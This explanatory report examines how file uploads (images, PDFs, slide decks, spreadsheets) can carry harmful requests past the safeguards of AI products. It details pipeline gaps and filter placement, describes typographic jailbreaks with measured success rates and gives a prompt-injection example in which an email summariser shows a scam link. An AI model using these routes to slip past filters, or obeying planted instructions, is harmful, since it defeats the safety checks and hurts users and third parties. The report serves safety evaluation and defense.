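# Uploaded images and documents as routes around the content safeguards of AI products

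## What an upload changes in an AI product's safeguards

Users of chat products such as ChatGPT can attach a photograph, PDF, slide deck or spreadsheet and ask about it. The product converts the file into input for a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies by training on very large amounts of text. The companies behind these products try to keep them from giving some kinds of help, such as instructions for making weapons or breaking into computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses the term "misuse safeguards" for the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model.

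A safeguard that works on typed words may not work on the same words inside a file. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from product testing at Microsoft. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input, usually refused to produce illegal content when testers typed the request, but often complied when the instructions appeared as text on an image. The paper does not name the model or give rates, so the example shows that the effect exists but not how large it is.

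### The model and the product around it

The model is the trained network that turns input into text. The product is everything the user deals with: the model, the app, the code that opens uploaded files, the filters and the account system. The upload pipeline is the part of the product that handles an uploaded file before it reaches the model. It can parse the file, render its pages as pictures, summarise or search its contents, and run optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text.

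Companies put the same model into many products. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these products can be vulnerable to very different attacks, depending on what surrounds the model. Weaknesses found by testing the model alone may not carry over to the finished product, and such testing will miss weaknesses in the input filters and databases around the model.

According to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the major laboratories have converged on using several safeguards at once, spread across the model, the application and the monitoring behind it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection. A classifier is a program that sorts content into categories, here roughly "allowed" and "not allowed". Four layers matter most for following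 an upload.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, so it acts on whatever input reaches the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports results on a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards and warns that they measure only one layer. Attacker models also wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so the rates don't indicate how the models handle ordinary traffic.

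Input and output filters are checks, separate from the model, on what goes into it and what comes out. OpenAI's monitor for Astra inspects both prompts and answers. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity, and a slower model then examines those conversations and blocks high-risk answers. According to the passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), xAI, the developer of Grok, combines safety training, standing instructions to the model, and input and output filters for queries about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Both companies aim these filters at specific subjects, so a harmful request on another subject may be subject to little besides refusal training before the answer appears.

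Some checks fit neither description. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists a model's internal computations among the things developers can monitor. OpenAI monitors them in Astra, and the system pauses a reply for a further check when patterns inside the network suggest a harmful answer is coming. Such a monitor runs after the upload pipeline has converted the file, so it at least operates on the same version as the model.

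Account-level monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that flag conversations or accounts, trained staff who review them in context, and bans for serious violations. With Astra, the company can also move an account into a more restrictive configuration. Much of this happens after the user has received an answer, so a test that counts answers from single conversations will mostly miss it.

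These layers can look different from outside. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes system-level refusals, where the product blocks the request and returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it declines. *UniSAFE* found no sign of working safety filters in any of the open-source models it tested. Results from a downloaded model of that kind therefore reflect its training and cannot establish how a commercial product with filters would behave.

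### Why the format of a request matters

A safeguard can act only on the content it receives. When a user types a harmful request, the input filter and the model receive the same text. If the user instead uploads a picture of that request, a filter built for typed text receives only the text typed alongside it, while the model receives the picture and can read the request if it is good enough at reading text in images. The filter may therefore pass the message even when it works as designed.

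When OpenAI first gave GPT-4 image input, its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) explained that moving written instructions into images defeats methods that search text for jailbreaks. OpenAI trained the model on additional image-and-text examples and added a check that runs OCR on images and scores the resulting words. In a test on screenshots of requests from a text refusal dataset, the model and the refusal system together reached the company's internal target of a 100% refusal rate. This is the developer's own figure from one dataset in 2023, but it suggests that images need not always bypass safeguards.

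An output filter that judges the answer alone should work equally well for typed and uploaded requests, because the answer is usually text whatever the format of the request. A filter that weighs the answer together with the prompt is more vulnerable. If the request was never extracted from the image as text, the filter lacks part of its evidence and may pass an ambiguous answer.

Conversion can also make a product look safer than it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues call a model "capability constrained" when it cannot understand the form in which a request arrives. They give the example of a small model that fails to decode text that a larger one reads easily. Similarly, a model that cannot read a blurred scan will not fulfil the request in it, but no safeguard has blocked that request, and a later model that reads better may fulfil it.

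### A user's own request and prompt injection

Harmful instructions in a file can come from the user or a third party. A user who wants a harmful answer may put the request in the upload. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a file against the interest of the user who uploads it. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction, which causes the assistant to show a malicious link to a user who only asked for a summary.

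A product should decline a user's own harmful request when it arrives in an uploaded file. If a third party has planted instructions in the file, which is prompt injection, the product should ignore them and carry on with the user's task, even though the file format may be identical. Account-level monitoring suits the first case because there is a misusing account to restrict, but in a prompt injection case it could punish the victim.

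Published work does not always distinguish between the terms. OpenAI calls it "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and "indirect" when the instructions are in third-party content. The Microsoft testers classified their image case under a standard technique called "LLM Prompt Injection", although the adversary was the user. Below, "prompt injection" refers only to instructions in third-party content.

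The safeguards discussed here concern the user's own request, but studies of prompt injection help show what reaches the model. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) studied PDFs whose extracted text differs from the visible page. They tested 25 kinds of discrepancy on seven commercial services, and every service was exposed to at least 12 of them. The same PDF could also yield different content depending on whether it went through a developer's programming interface, a cloud provider or a web chat. They conclude that exposure depends mainly on the software that ingests the file, "not model identity alone". The study is good evidence that products differ in what they pass to the model. In its scenario, however, the attacker controls the file but not the user's prompt, and the planted text consisted of harmless claims, so the study does not test whether a model would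 refuse a harmful request.

### Measuring the difference

Red teaming is a systematic search for a system's weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes dedicated people or teams who look for vulnerabilities and potential for misuse, often by searching for inputs that make the system misbehave. The AI Security Institute notes that red teaming can target all the safeguards together or a single component. Any reported figure needs to come with a note of which was tested, because the same model can give very different results alone and inside a product.

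The usual figure is the attack success rate: the share of harmful test requests that the tested model or product fulfils. A judge, human or automated, decides for each reply whether it counts as a success. The format gap is the attack success rate for one upload format minus the rate for the same requests typed as text. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply notation that makes the comparison exact. Let $P_1, \dots, P_n$ be the harmful requests, $L$ the product, and $\tau_f$ the step that puts a request into format $f$. The judge $J$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Then

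$$\text{ASR}_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau_f(P_i));\,P_i\big), \qquad \text{Gap}_f = \text{ASR}_f - \text{ASR}_{\text{text}}.$$

For typed text, $\tau$ leaves the request unchanged.

Suppose a tester types 200 harmful requests into the product and 12 get a harmful answer, a rate of 6%. The tester then uploads the same requests as PDFs, and 42 get a harmful answer, a rate of 21%. The format gap for PDFs is 15 percentage points. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 22 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 requests, a 15-point gap would be a difference of three answers, which could easily be due to chance.

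Making a valid comparison between attack success rates is harder than estimating them precisely. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many such comparisons are between unlike things. They say the underlying quantities must be worth comparing and the rates must measure them validly. For example, a new treatment isn't shown to be better because its two-year survival rate exceeds the old treatment's three-year rate. Testers would make the same mistake with uploads if they typed each request once but tried each file several times and counted the best result, because the gap would partly reflect the extra attempts. Rewording the request for the file version also spoils the comparison, because the wording and the format have both changed.

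The judge is another source of error. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two automated judges from different model families and found that they differed substantially in deciding whether a model had complied with a harmful request. Using the same judge for both formats removes some of this error, but probably not all, because a reply to an uploaded document may be a summary or commentary, and a judge that is reliable on direct answers could be less reliable on those.

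The two judges agreed much better on false refusals. A false refusal occurs when a product refuses or blocks a harmless request, such as a toxicologist's question about a lecture handout. Testers need to measure the false refusal rate because a product that rejected every upload would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

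### Which part failed

A gap between formats does not show which part of a product is at fault. Two products could both answer 6% of typed requests and 21% of the same requests in PDFs, as in the example above, for different reasons. In the first, the model would answer 21% of the requests in either format, but an input filter catches most of those when they are typed and receives nothing from PDFs. The second has no input filter, and its model refuses typed requests fairly reliably but refuses the same requests less often when they arrive as page images. The first company has to connect its filter to the upload pipeline, since retraining the model would still leave uploads unfiltered. The second has to improve its refusal training or add a filter.

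When an upload succeeds where typed text fails, the main question is which part of the product failed. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute their own case to insufficient safety training in the model. The testers sent their images to the model's programming interface, with no consumer app in between, which gives some support to that explanation. They do not say whether a filter also screened typed input at that interface. If one did, it may have caused some of the typed refusals, and the case would be more like the product with the disconnected filter.

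## How products turn uploaded files into model input

A language model takes in text and images as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in text, or a small patch of an image. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The upload pipeline has to convert each file into tokens before the model can process it. Most conversions lose something, and what they lose varies between products, subscription plans and sometimes models from the same company.

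Developers describe the conversion most fully for their application programming interfaces (APIs), which other companies' software uses to send files to a model. The help pages for the consumer apps are less detailed and change more often. The pipeline that testers used in an older test may no longer exist.

### Images

Images go through the fewest steps before reaching the model. The product resizes the image if necessary, cuts it into patches and passes them to a vision-language model together with whatever the user typed. The model recognizes words in the picture directly, and OpenAI documents no earlier step that converts them to text.

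How well it can read them depends partly on the resizing. In OpenAI's vision guide for developers, as it stood in October 2026, the developer chooses a detail level and the API cuts the resized picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. For a picture of width $w$ and height $h$ after resizing, GPT-6 Astra uses

$$\text{tokens} = \big\lceil 1.2 \times \lceil w/32 \rceil \times \lceil h/32 \rceil \big\rceil,$$

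where the brackets mean rounding up. Take a screenshot of 2048 by 2048 pixels. It needs 4,096 patches, but the "high" level allows only 2,500, so the API shrinks it to 1600 by 1600 and the model receives 3,000 tokens. At the "low" level the picture has to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, which comes to 308 tokens. A letter that was 20 pixels tall in the original is about 16 pixels tall at "high" and 5 pixels tall at "low". The model probably can't read text that small, so a harmless answer at "low" may be due to the resizing alone.

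Testers need to record the detail level, but the label alone isn't enough. On GPT-5.4, "low" allows more patches than "high" (6,144 against 2,500). By default, Astra gets the picture at its original size unless it is extremely large, while GPT-5.4 gets the "high" version.

As of September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* states that the app resizes images before analysis and that the model does not process their original file names or metadata (information stored with the picture, such as the date it was taken). The FAQ does not give a target size.

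### PDFs

A PDF stores instructions for drawing each page, including the position and font of each character and the position of each picture. Most PDFs also have a text layer, which records the letters that the drawn characters stand for. Copying a sentence from a PDF copies it from this layer. A pipeline can either extract the text or render the pages. Text extraction reads the text layer and tries to put the words in reading order, but it loses charts, diagrams and most of the layout. Page rendering turns each page into a picture, which the model then reads.

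A scanned page is an image, so it has no text layer unless a program has run OCR on it and stored the result in the file. Without that layer, text extraction alone returns nothing from the page.

The three big developer APIs now give models both the text extracted from a PDF and images of its pages. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, as of November 2026, the API sends both to any model with vision, from GPT-4o onwards. Anthropic's *PDF support*, also as of November 2026, describes the same arrangement for Claude, which receives an image of every page alongside that page's extracted text. Google's *Document understanding*, as of October 2026, states under the technical details that since Gemini 3 the Gemini API also extracts the text embedded in a PDF and gives it to the model, although the page introduces PDF handling as "native vision", which suggests that the model works from images alone.

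So the model normally gets every page twice, as text and as an image. The two versions usually agree, but none of the three guides explains which one the model should follow when they don't. The guides also don't mention OCR for scanned pages. If the pipeline doesn't run it, a scanned request reaches the model only as an image.

The page images also vary in size. OpenAI lets developers choose "low" or "high" detail for PDFs, and the setting affects only the images, since the API includes the extracted text either way. The default is "high" for GPT-5.6 and later models and "low" for earlier ones. A tester who sends the same PDF to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 with default settings therefore changes both the model and the sharpness of the pages. Google scales large pages down to at most 3072 by 3072 pixels and small ones up to 768 by 768.

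#### Same model, different route

What a model receives from a file can depend on the interface the developer uses. In September 2025 Anthropic warned customers about the Converse API, one of two interfaces to Claude on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Unless the developer had turned on citations, Converse fell back to basic text extraction, and Claude did not receive the charts and images. The other interface, InvokeModel, had no such restriction. Anthropic described the Converse limit as a known constraint that it was working on, so it may no longer apply.

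Anthropic's Claude app handles PDFs differently depending on their length. According to Anthropic's March 2026 help page, Claude processes only the text of PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. The May 2026 help page confirms that Claude receives the visual elements of PDFs under 100 pages. If a company report grows from 90 pages to 110, the model therefore no longer receives a chart on page 5. The two help pages contradict each other on PDFs of more than 1,000 pages. According to the March version, users can't upload them, but according to the May version, Claude reads their text.

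#### PDFs in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's documented handling of PDFs changed during 2026. In June, OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* stated that only ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, could use the images in a PDF. On every other plan, ChatGPT would "extract digital text from the file and discard any images". OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ*, from the same month, gave the same rule and listed Free, Pro, Team and Edu accounts as excluded.

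That rule no longer appears in OpenAI's help pages. As of December 2026, OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can analyse both text and images in PDFs, including charts and diagrams, and does not limit this to Enterprise. It lists document uploads as available on Free and paid plans. By late November, the old FAQ's address already led to the same merged page, and a list of help articles from that month, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, no longer included the article on visual retrieval. OpenAI does not explicitly announce the change, and it warns that what ChatGPT can do with a file depends on the model and the tools available in the chat. But the other plans probably no longer discard the images in PDFs that users attach to a chat.

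The same scanned page could therefore give different results when tested on a Plus account in early June and again in December, even with no change in refusal training or filters. In June the pipeline would probably have discarded the request, whereas by December the model could read it.

The one remaining exception is files stored in a project (a folder of related chats) or as "knowledge" in a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT). OpenAI handles these files differently from direct attachments and says that embedded images "may not be included automatically". ChatGPT processes both the text and the embedded images of a PDF attached directly to a chat, even inside a project.

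### Word files and slide decks

A modern Word or PowerPoint file is a bundle of smaller files, with the text in some and the pictures in others. The pipelines mostly extract only the text.

OpenAI's API extracts only text from documents that are not PDFs, so embedded images and charts never reach the model. The company advises developers to convert the file to PDF if they need the charts. ChatGPT Enterprise followed the same rule in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, which gives users the same advice. The December help page tells users to upload images separately if ChatGPT doesn't support embedded images for their file, but doesn't list the affected file types.

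In the Claude app, Anthropic likewise extracts only text from non-PDF documents (March 2026). Google treats non-PDF documents sent to the Gemini API as plain text, which loses charts, formatting and HTML tags. It gives text, Markdown, HTML and XML files as examples but doesn't mention Word or PowerPoint.

These rules affect how to interpret differences in test results between file formats. Suppose testers put the same written request into a slide deck and into a PDF exported from it. OpenAI's API converts the deck to text, so the model's input differs from a typed request only in the surrounding text, such as the other slides and any label that marks the text as a document. For the PDF, the API also adds an image of every page. If the PDF gets more harmful answers than the deck, the page images are a likely cause. If both get more than the typed request, the images can't be the whole explanation.

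A company's choice of interfaces can determine whether the company or the developer converts a file. OpenAI has two main interfaces for conversations with its models. The newer one, Responses, accepts all these file types. The older one, Chat Completions, accepts only PDFs, and OpenAI tells developers to read any other file in their own application and send the contents as text. OpenAI then receives ordinary text, with nothing to show that it came from a file unless the developer adds a note.

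### Spreadsheets

A large spreadsheet would fill a context window with numbers, so the products cut it down or keep most of it outside the model.

OpenAI's API parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in a spreadsheet, and adds information about the column headers and a summary written by a model. If a workbook has sheets of 400, 1,000 and 5,000 rows, the API parses 2,400 of the 6,400 rows. If a test puts a request in row 4,000 of the last sheet, the API does not parse that row, so the model cannot refuse the request because it never receives it.

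Another model, or at least another run of a model, first summarizes the spreadsheet, and the main model receives this summary alongside the parsed rows. OpenAI does not say which model writes the summary or whether any filter checks it. The summary might soften a harmful request, omit it, or state it more plainly than the spreadsheet does, which could make the main model more or less likely to comply.

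In June 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise instead usually sent spreadsheets to Code Interpreter, a tool that runs Python programs. The model writes a short program to open the file, the tool runs it, and the printed output goes back into the model's context. The model therefore receives the cells its code prints, partway through its work rather than with the user's question. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a translation of ten rows of text in a CSV file, a simple text format for tables. ChatGPT would try to translate them with a Python library, which is less accurate than having the model translate them directly.

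OpenAI's article is not quite consistent about this routing. OpenAI writes in one place that ChatGPT Enterprise will "always" use Code Interpreter for spreadsheets, and in another that it "most commonly defaults" to it. ChatGPT Enterprise read a table stored in the text format JSON as plain text, but a user could ask for Code Interpreter in the prompt. Because the file extension doesn't reliably show which tool ran, a tester comparing a typed request with a spreadsheet upload should check.

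### Documents too long for the context window

When a document does not fit, a product can reject it, truncate it or make the rest searchable. As of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude API accepts up to 600 PDF pages per request, or 100 if the request's context window is under a million tokens, and Anthropic suggests that developers split large files into chunks. A dense PDF can fill the context window before it reaches the page limit, since each page's text typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens and the page image takes more. Google accepts 1,000 pages and counts 258 tokens for each, or 258,000 for a file at the limit. Google's token count is not directly comparable with Anthropic's because, for Gemini 3 models, Google doesn't charge for the text it extracts.

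ChatGPT makes the rest searchable. The usual method is to cut the document into short passages, or chunks, and compute an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI keeps the results in a private index for the user's files. When the user asks a question, the model writes a search phrase, and the index returns the chunks that match it by keyword or by meaning. The system adds only those chunks to the context window with the question. For PDFs that contain pictures, the index links images to the surrounding text and can return both.

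According to an OpenAI help article from June 2026, the models in ChatGPT Enterprise had a context window of 128,000 tokens, of which uploaded documents could take up to 110,000. If the documents fit within that limit, their full text went into the context window. If a single document was too long, its first 110,000 tokens went into the context window and the rest went only into the search index.

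With several documents that were too long together, the product divided the space in two stages. It first shared 55,000 tokens equally among the files. It then shared the other 55,000 in proportion to how much of each file was still left over. For $n$ files of lengths $L_1, \dots, L_n$, each at least as long as its equal share, the number of tokens in context from file $i$ is

$$c_i = \frac{55{,}000}{n} + 55{,}000 \times \frac{L_i - 55{,}000/n}{\sum_{j} L_j - 55{,}000}.$$

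Suppose a user uploads files of 20,000, 60,000 and 120,000 tokens. Each gets 18,333 tokens in the first stage. That leaves 1,667, 41,667 and 101,667 tokens, or 145,000 in total, so in the second stage each file gets about 38% of its remainder.

| File length | Equal share | Proportional share | In context | Reachable only by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18,333 | 632 | 18,965 | 1,035 |
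| 60,000 | 18,333 | 15,805 | 34,138 | 25,862 |
| 120,000 | 18,333 | 38,563 | 56,897 | 63,103 |

The figures are rounded. Almost all of the shortest file is in context, but less than half of the longest. If the user had uploaded the longest file alone, 110,000 of its 120,000 tokens would have been in context, and a paragraph 80,000 tokens into it would have reached the model with every question. In the batch of three, that paragraph probably reaches the model only if a search retrieves it. This assumes that the product takes the opening of each file, which OpenAI states only for single documents.

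OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to the unused part of an equal share when a file is very short. With files of 5,000 and 200,000 tokens, each file's equal share is 27,500 tokens, so the short file leaves 22,500 unused. The long file gets 105,000 tokens if those are reassigned to it and 82,500 if they aren't.

All these numbers may be out of date, since OpenAI warned in the article that the details were "subject to change without notice". In November the company's list of Enterprise help articles still included it, but with a new description, so someone had at least revised it. The two-stage rule is best treated as a documented example of how such a system can work. ChatGPT separately limits the size of uploaded files. As of December 2026 the cap for text documents is 2 million tokens per file, and the June rule would put only 5.5% of a document of that size in context.

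Search adds a source of error to safety tests, because a request deep inside a long file can get a harmful answer only if a search finds it. In the June article, GPT-series models ran one search per prompt, while OpenAI's o-series models, which are trained to reason at length, typically ran two or three. If the search finds the relevant passage in 60% of trials and the model fulfils 20% of the requests it receives, the measured attack success rate is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 12\%$. If the company then improves its search to find the passage 90% of the time, the rate rises to 18%, even though the model is no less safe.

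### The routes side by side

| File | OpenAI API (Oct–Nov 2026) | Claude API (Nov 2026) | Gemini API (Oct 2026) | ChatGPT (June–Dec 2026) | Claude app (Mar–May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Resized, then read by the model | Read by the model | Read by the model | Resized, then read by the model | Read by the model |
| PDF | Text and page images | Text and page images | Page images; also embedded text since Gemini 3 | Text and images when attached to a chat; on Enterprise only in June | Text and visuals under 100 pages; text only from 101 to 1,000 |
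| Word file, slides | Text only | — | Plain text | Text only on Enterprise in June; now unclear | Text only |
| Spreadsheet | Up to 1,000 rows per sheet, plus a model-written summary | — | — | Usually a Python tool on Enterprise in June | Text only |
| Too long for the context window | Separate search tool, if the developer uses it | Page limit; the developer splits the file | Limit of 1,000 pages or 50 MB | Part in context, the rest by search, on Enterprise in June | Files in a project must fit the context window |

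A dash means the documents cited above do not cover that combination. Google treats non-PDF documents in general as plain text but gives no separate rule for spreadsheets.

### Where the safety filters sit

The developers wrote these guides for people who want good answers about their files, so the guides focus on file sizes, costs and legibility and leave out much of what a safety tester would want to know. None of them names the software that extracts the text or specifies whether a slide's speaker notes or a document's comments count as text. In the code examples from OpenAI and Anthropic, the file sits inside the user's message next to the question. Neither company explains whether the model gets any further sign that someone else may have written the file. Such a sign would help to separate a user's request from prompt injection.

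The biggest omission is where the filters run. A filter could run on the raw file at upload, on the text the pipeline extracts from it, or on the finished input just before the model receives it. OpenAI documents two checks at upload. As of November 2026, it scans image and file inputs to its API for child sexual abuse material "upon submission", and keeps a flagged image for manual review even for customers whose data it otherwise does not retain. It also blocks CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Each check covers one narrow kind of content, so neither shows that OpenAI screens a file at upload for other content, such as a written request for help with a weapon.

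Other classifiers do run on API traffic. OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI does not specify which version of an uploaded file the classifiers examine, or whether they finish before the user gets an answer. The monitor that OpenAI describes for Astra inspects "prompts", but that could mean the typed question alone or the question plus everything the pipeline adds to it. Anthropic's and Google's guides to PDFs do not discuss safety filters.

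Where a filter runs matters most when the pipeline creates new material or delays passing uploaded material to the model. A filter that runs only at upload can't check a model-written summary of a spreadsheet or the output of a Python program that the model writes later, because neither exists yet. A filter that runs only on the model's input checks just the chunks of a long file that a search returns. The rest goes unchecked until a later question retrieves it, which for a file in a project may be weeks after the upload. This could be a sensible design, since text that never reaches the model can't produce a harmful answer, but it works only if the filter runs again after each search.

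It is unclear whether a filter receives a PDF's text layer, its page images or both. OpenAI's 2026 file documentation does not specify whether the company runs anything like its 2023 OCR check on a PDF's page images.

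## Harmful requests written as text inside images

A typographic request is a request written as visible text inside an image, such as a screenshot of a sentence or a photograph of a handwritten note. The upload pipeline does little to the image beyond resizing it, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the model can read the words and, if it can, whether it declines.

Some published tests found that models gave more harmful answers when a harmful request was written in an image than when it was typed, while others found fewer. Much of the disagreement comes from which prompts the testers chose and how they counted replies to images that the model had misread.

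### How a model reads words in a picture

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns patches of the picture into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. A connector projects those embeddings into the space where the language model represents typed words. The language model then processes the projected embeddings and the typed text as one sequence and generates a reply.

Let $I$ be the image and $x$ the typed text. If $g$ is the image encoder, $W$ the connector and $E$ the step that turns typed tokens into embeddings, the language model receives

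$$h = \big[\,W(g(I)),\; E(x)\,\big]$$

and chooses each token $y_k$ of the reply with probability $p(y_k \mid h, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$. When a user types a harmful request, the request is in $E(x)$. In a typographic request, $E(x)$ contains at most a neutral sentence that points to the picture, and the harmful words are in $W(g(I))$.

Models learn to read pictures by training on captions, documents and questions about images, most of which are harmless. This training teaches them to connect a picture of a word with the word's meaning. Refusal training on typed requests teaches them to decline when certain patterns appear in their internal representation of the input. A picture of a request may produce patterns similar enough to those from typed text for the model to understand the request without triggering a refusal. Developers can add images to refusal training, but a model whose refusal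 training used only typed requests may not generalise to images.

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) reported an average attack success rate of 82.5% for typographic requests on six open models of that time. Newer models resist the same method much better. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reran it on six recent models and reported single-try success rates from 3.0% for GPT-5.2 to 37.0% for Qwen3-VL-235B. The two studies used different test requests and judges, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

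One reason for the improvement may be that words trigger refusals even when they appear in an image. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten open models for neurons that drive refusals. They set each candidate neuron to its average value on safe requests and measured whether the model became less likely to refuse harmful requests. For typed requests, they found an average of 88 such neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Disabling them cut refusals of similar harmful requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. When they repeated the search with harmful pictures, mostly photographs, they found at most nine neurons in any model, and disabling those had little effect.

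Li and colleagues also paired a neutral typed question with either a harmful picture or an image of harmful text. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the time with the pictures and 89.2% with the text. They conclude that the model reads the words in the image, which reactivates the refusal mechanism it learned from text. Disabling the text neurons lowered refusals across the image conditions too, which supports that explanation. If it is right, a model that reads text in images well should often be good at refusing harmful requests written there, but it may still struggle with harmful content that a picture conveys without words.

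### Typed and rendered prompts on four models

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Cisco researchers Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) ran one of the larger direct comparisons of typed requests and requests written in images. They sent each of 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public collection of harmful test prompts, as typed text and as a picture of black text on a white background, at twelve font sizes. They call the technique "typographic prompt injection", but this report calls it a typographic request because the picture contains the user's only request.

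The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 from the French company Mistral, and Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They accessed the first three through Microsoft's Azure cloud with the guardrails turned off and ran Qwen themselves. They used GPT-4o to judge every reply, including its own. A reply counted as a success if it contained any information useful for the harmful purpose, even if it also contained warnings.

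| Model | Typed text | Best image result | Format gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | −27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | −25.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | −0.7 |

Images worked no better than typed text on any of the four, even though the comparison slightly favoured images because it used the best result from twelve font sizes against a single typed result.

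Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Mistral's two rates as comparable, but with 1,000 prompts a difference of 9.5 points is too large to be chance. For Qwen, the data don't show a difference in either direction. When the team reran the font size behind Qwen's best result as the baseline for another experiment, they got 43.4% instead of 48.2%, so a gap of less than a point means little for this model.

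These results describe models without the filters that a finished product may have. Suppose a product adds an input filter that can't read images but blocks half of the typed prompts that would otherwise succeed. Mistral's typed rate would fall to 42.5% while its image rate stayed at 75.5%, so the gap would change from −9.5 points to +33. Qwen's gap would become about +24, and Claude's would nearly disappear. Uploading an image can therefore be the easier route in a product even when the underlying model is no weaker against images than against text.

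### Prompts designed for typed input

Many of the prompts in this test had features that might not work in a picture. In 229 of them, a method called GCG had added a string of characters to the request. GCG finds the string by testing how changes to its tokens affect a model's output, so the string's effect depends on how the model processes typed tokens. A picture of the string reaches the model as image patches and may not have the same effect.

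Another 582 prompts used ordinary jailbreak wording. The rest came from TAP and GPTFuzz, two automated methods that generate readable prompts. Balakrishnan and colleagues broke down the results by prompt type, using a single font size for the images. Each cell gives the rate for typed prompts, followed by the rate for images.

| Prompt type | Number | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
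|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 229 | 76.4% → 4.9% | 59.4% → 11.4% | 95.6% → 74.7% | 71.6% → 72.9% |
| TAP | 125 | 71.2% → 38.4% | 51.2% → 19.2% | 84.0% → 80.0% | 58.4% → 56.8% |
| GPTFuzz | 62 | 50.0% → 0.0% | 24.2% → 12.9% | 67.7% → 58.1% | 33.9% → 38.7% |
| Ordinary jailbreak | 582 | 10.1% → 2.2% | 42.8% → 21.0% | 82.8% → 73.7% | 39.3% → 37.5% |

The GCG prompts account for a large part of GPT-4o's gap between typed and image prompts. Without them, its typed rate is about 23% and its image rate about 8%, so the gap shrinks from 28 points to 15. Claude's gap is still about 23 points without them. Broken character strings can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary jailbreak wording survives rendering intact, and its success still fell by half on Claude and by more than three quarters on GPT-4o.

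Qwen answered the GCG prompts about equally often in both formats. Perhaps it would have answered many of the underlying requests without the added string.

All four types are jailbreaks, which people developed mainly against typed input. This gives the typed versions an advantage that a plain harmful question would not get from being typed. The study is good evidence that turning a typed jailbreak into an image rarely makes it work better, but weaker evidence about requests without jailbreak wording.

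Azulay and colleagues found the opposite on Claude Haiku 4.5. A visual encoding succeeded on 15.1% of requests on a single try, compared with 4.4% for its textual equivalent. Counting the best of five tries, the rates were 40.9% and 10.7%.

### Failing to read and refusing

A low attack success rate on hard-to-read text doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused the requests, since it may have been unable to read them. At the smallest font size in the Cisco test, the attack success rate was 0.3% on GPT-4o, 1.2% on Claude, 15.0% on Mistral and 23.9% on Qwen. The rates rose steeply as the letters grew, then levelled off. Heavy blur had a similar effect to tiny letters, cutting Claude's rate from 18.0% to 0.7% and Mistral's from 74.5% to 26.7%.

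Tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved Mistral's rate and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that Claude's rate fell from 18.0% to 8.3%, though they describe the model, like GPT-4o, as relatively stable under rotation.

Misreading the text in an image lowers the measured attack success rate, just as a failed search of a long document does. A model that reads every image and fulfils 8% of the requests has the same rate as one that reads only 20% of the images and fulfils 40% of the requests in them. Testers can tell the two models apart by putting harmless requests into images of the same size and quality and counting how many each model carries out correctly.

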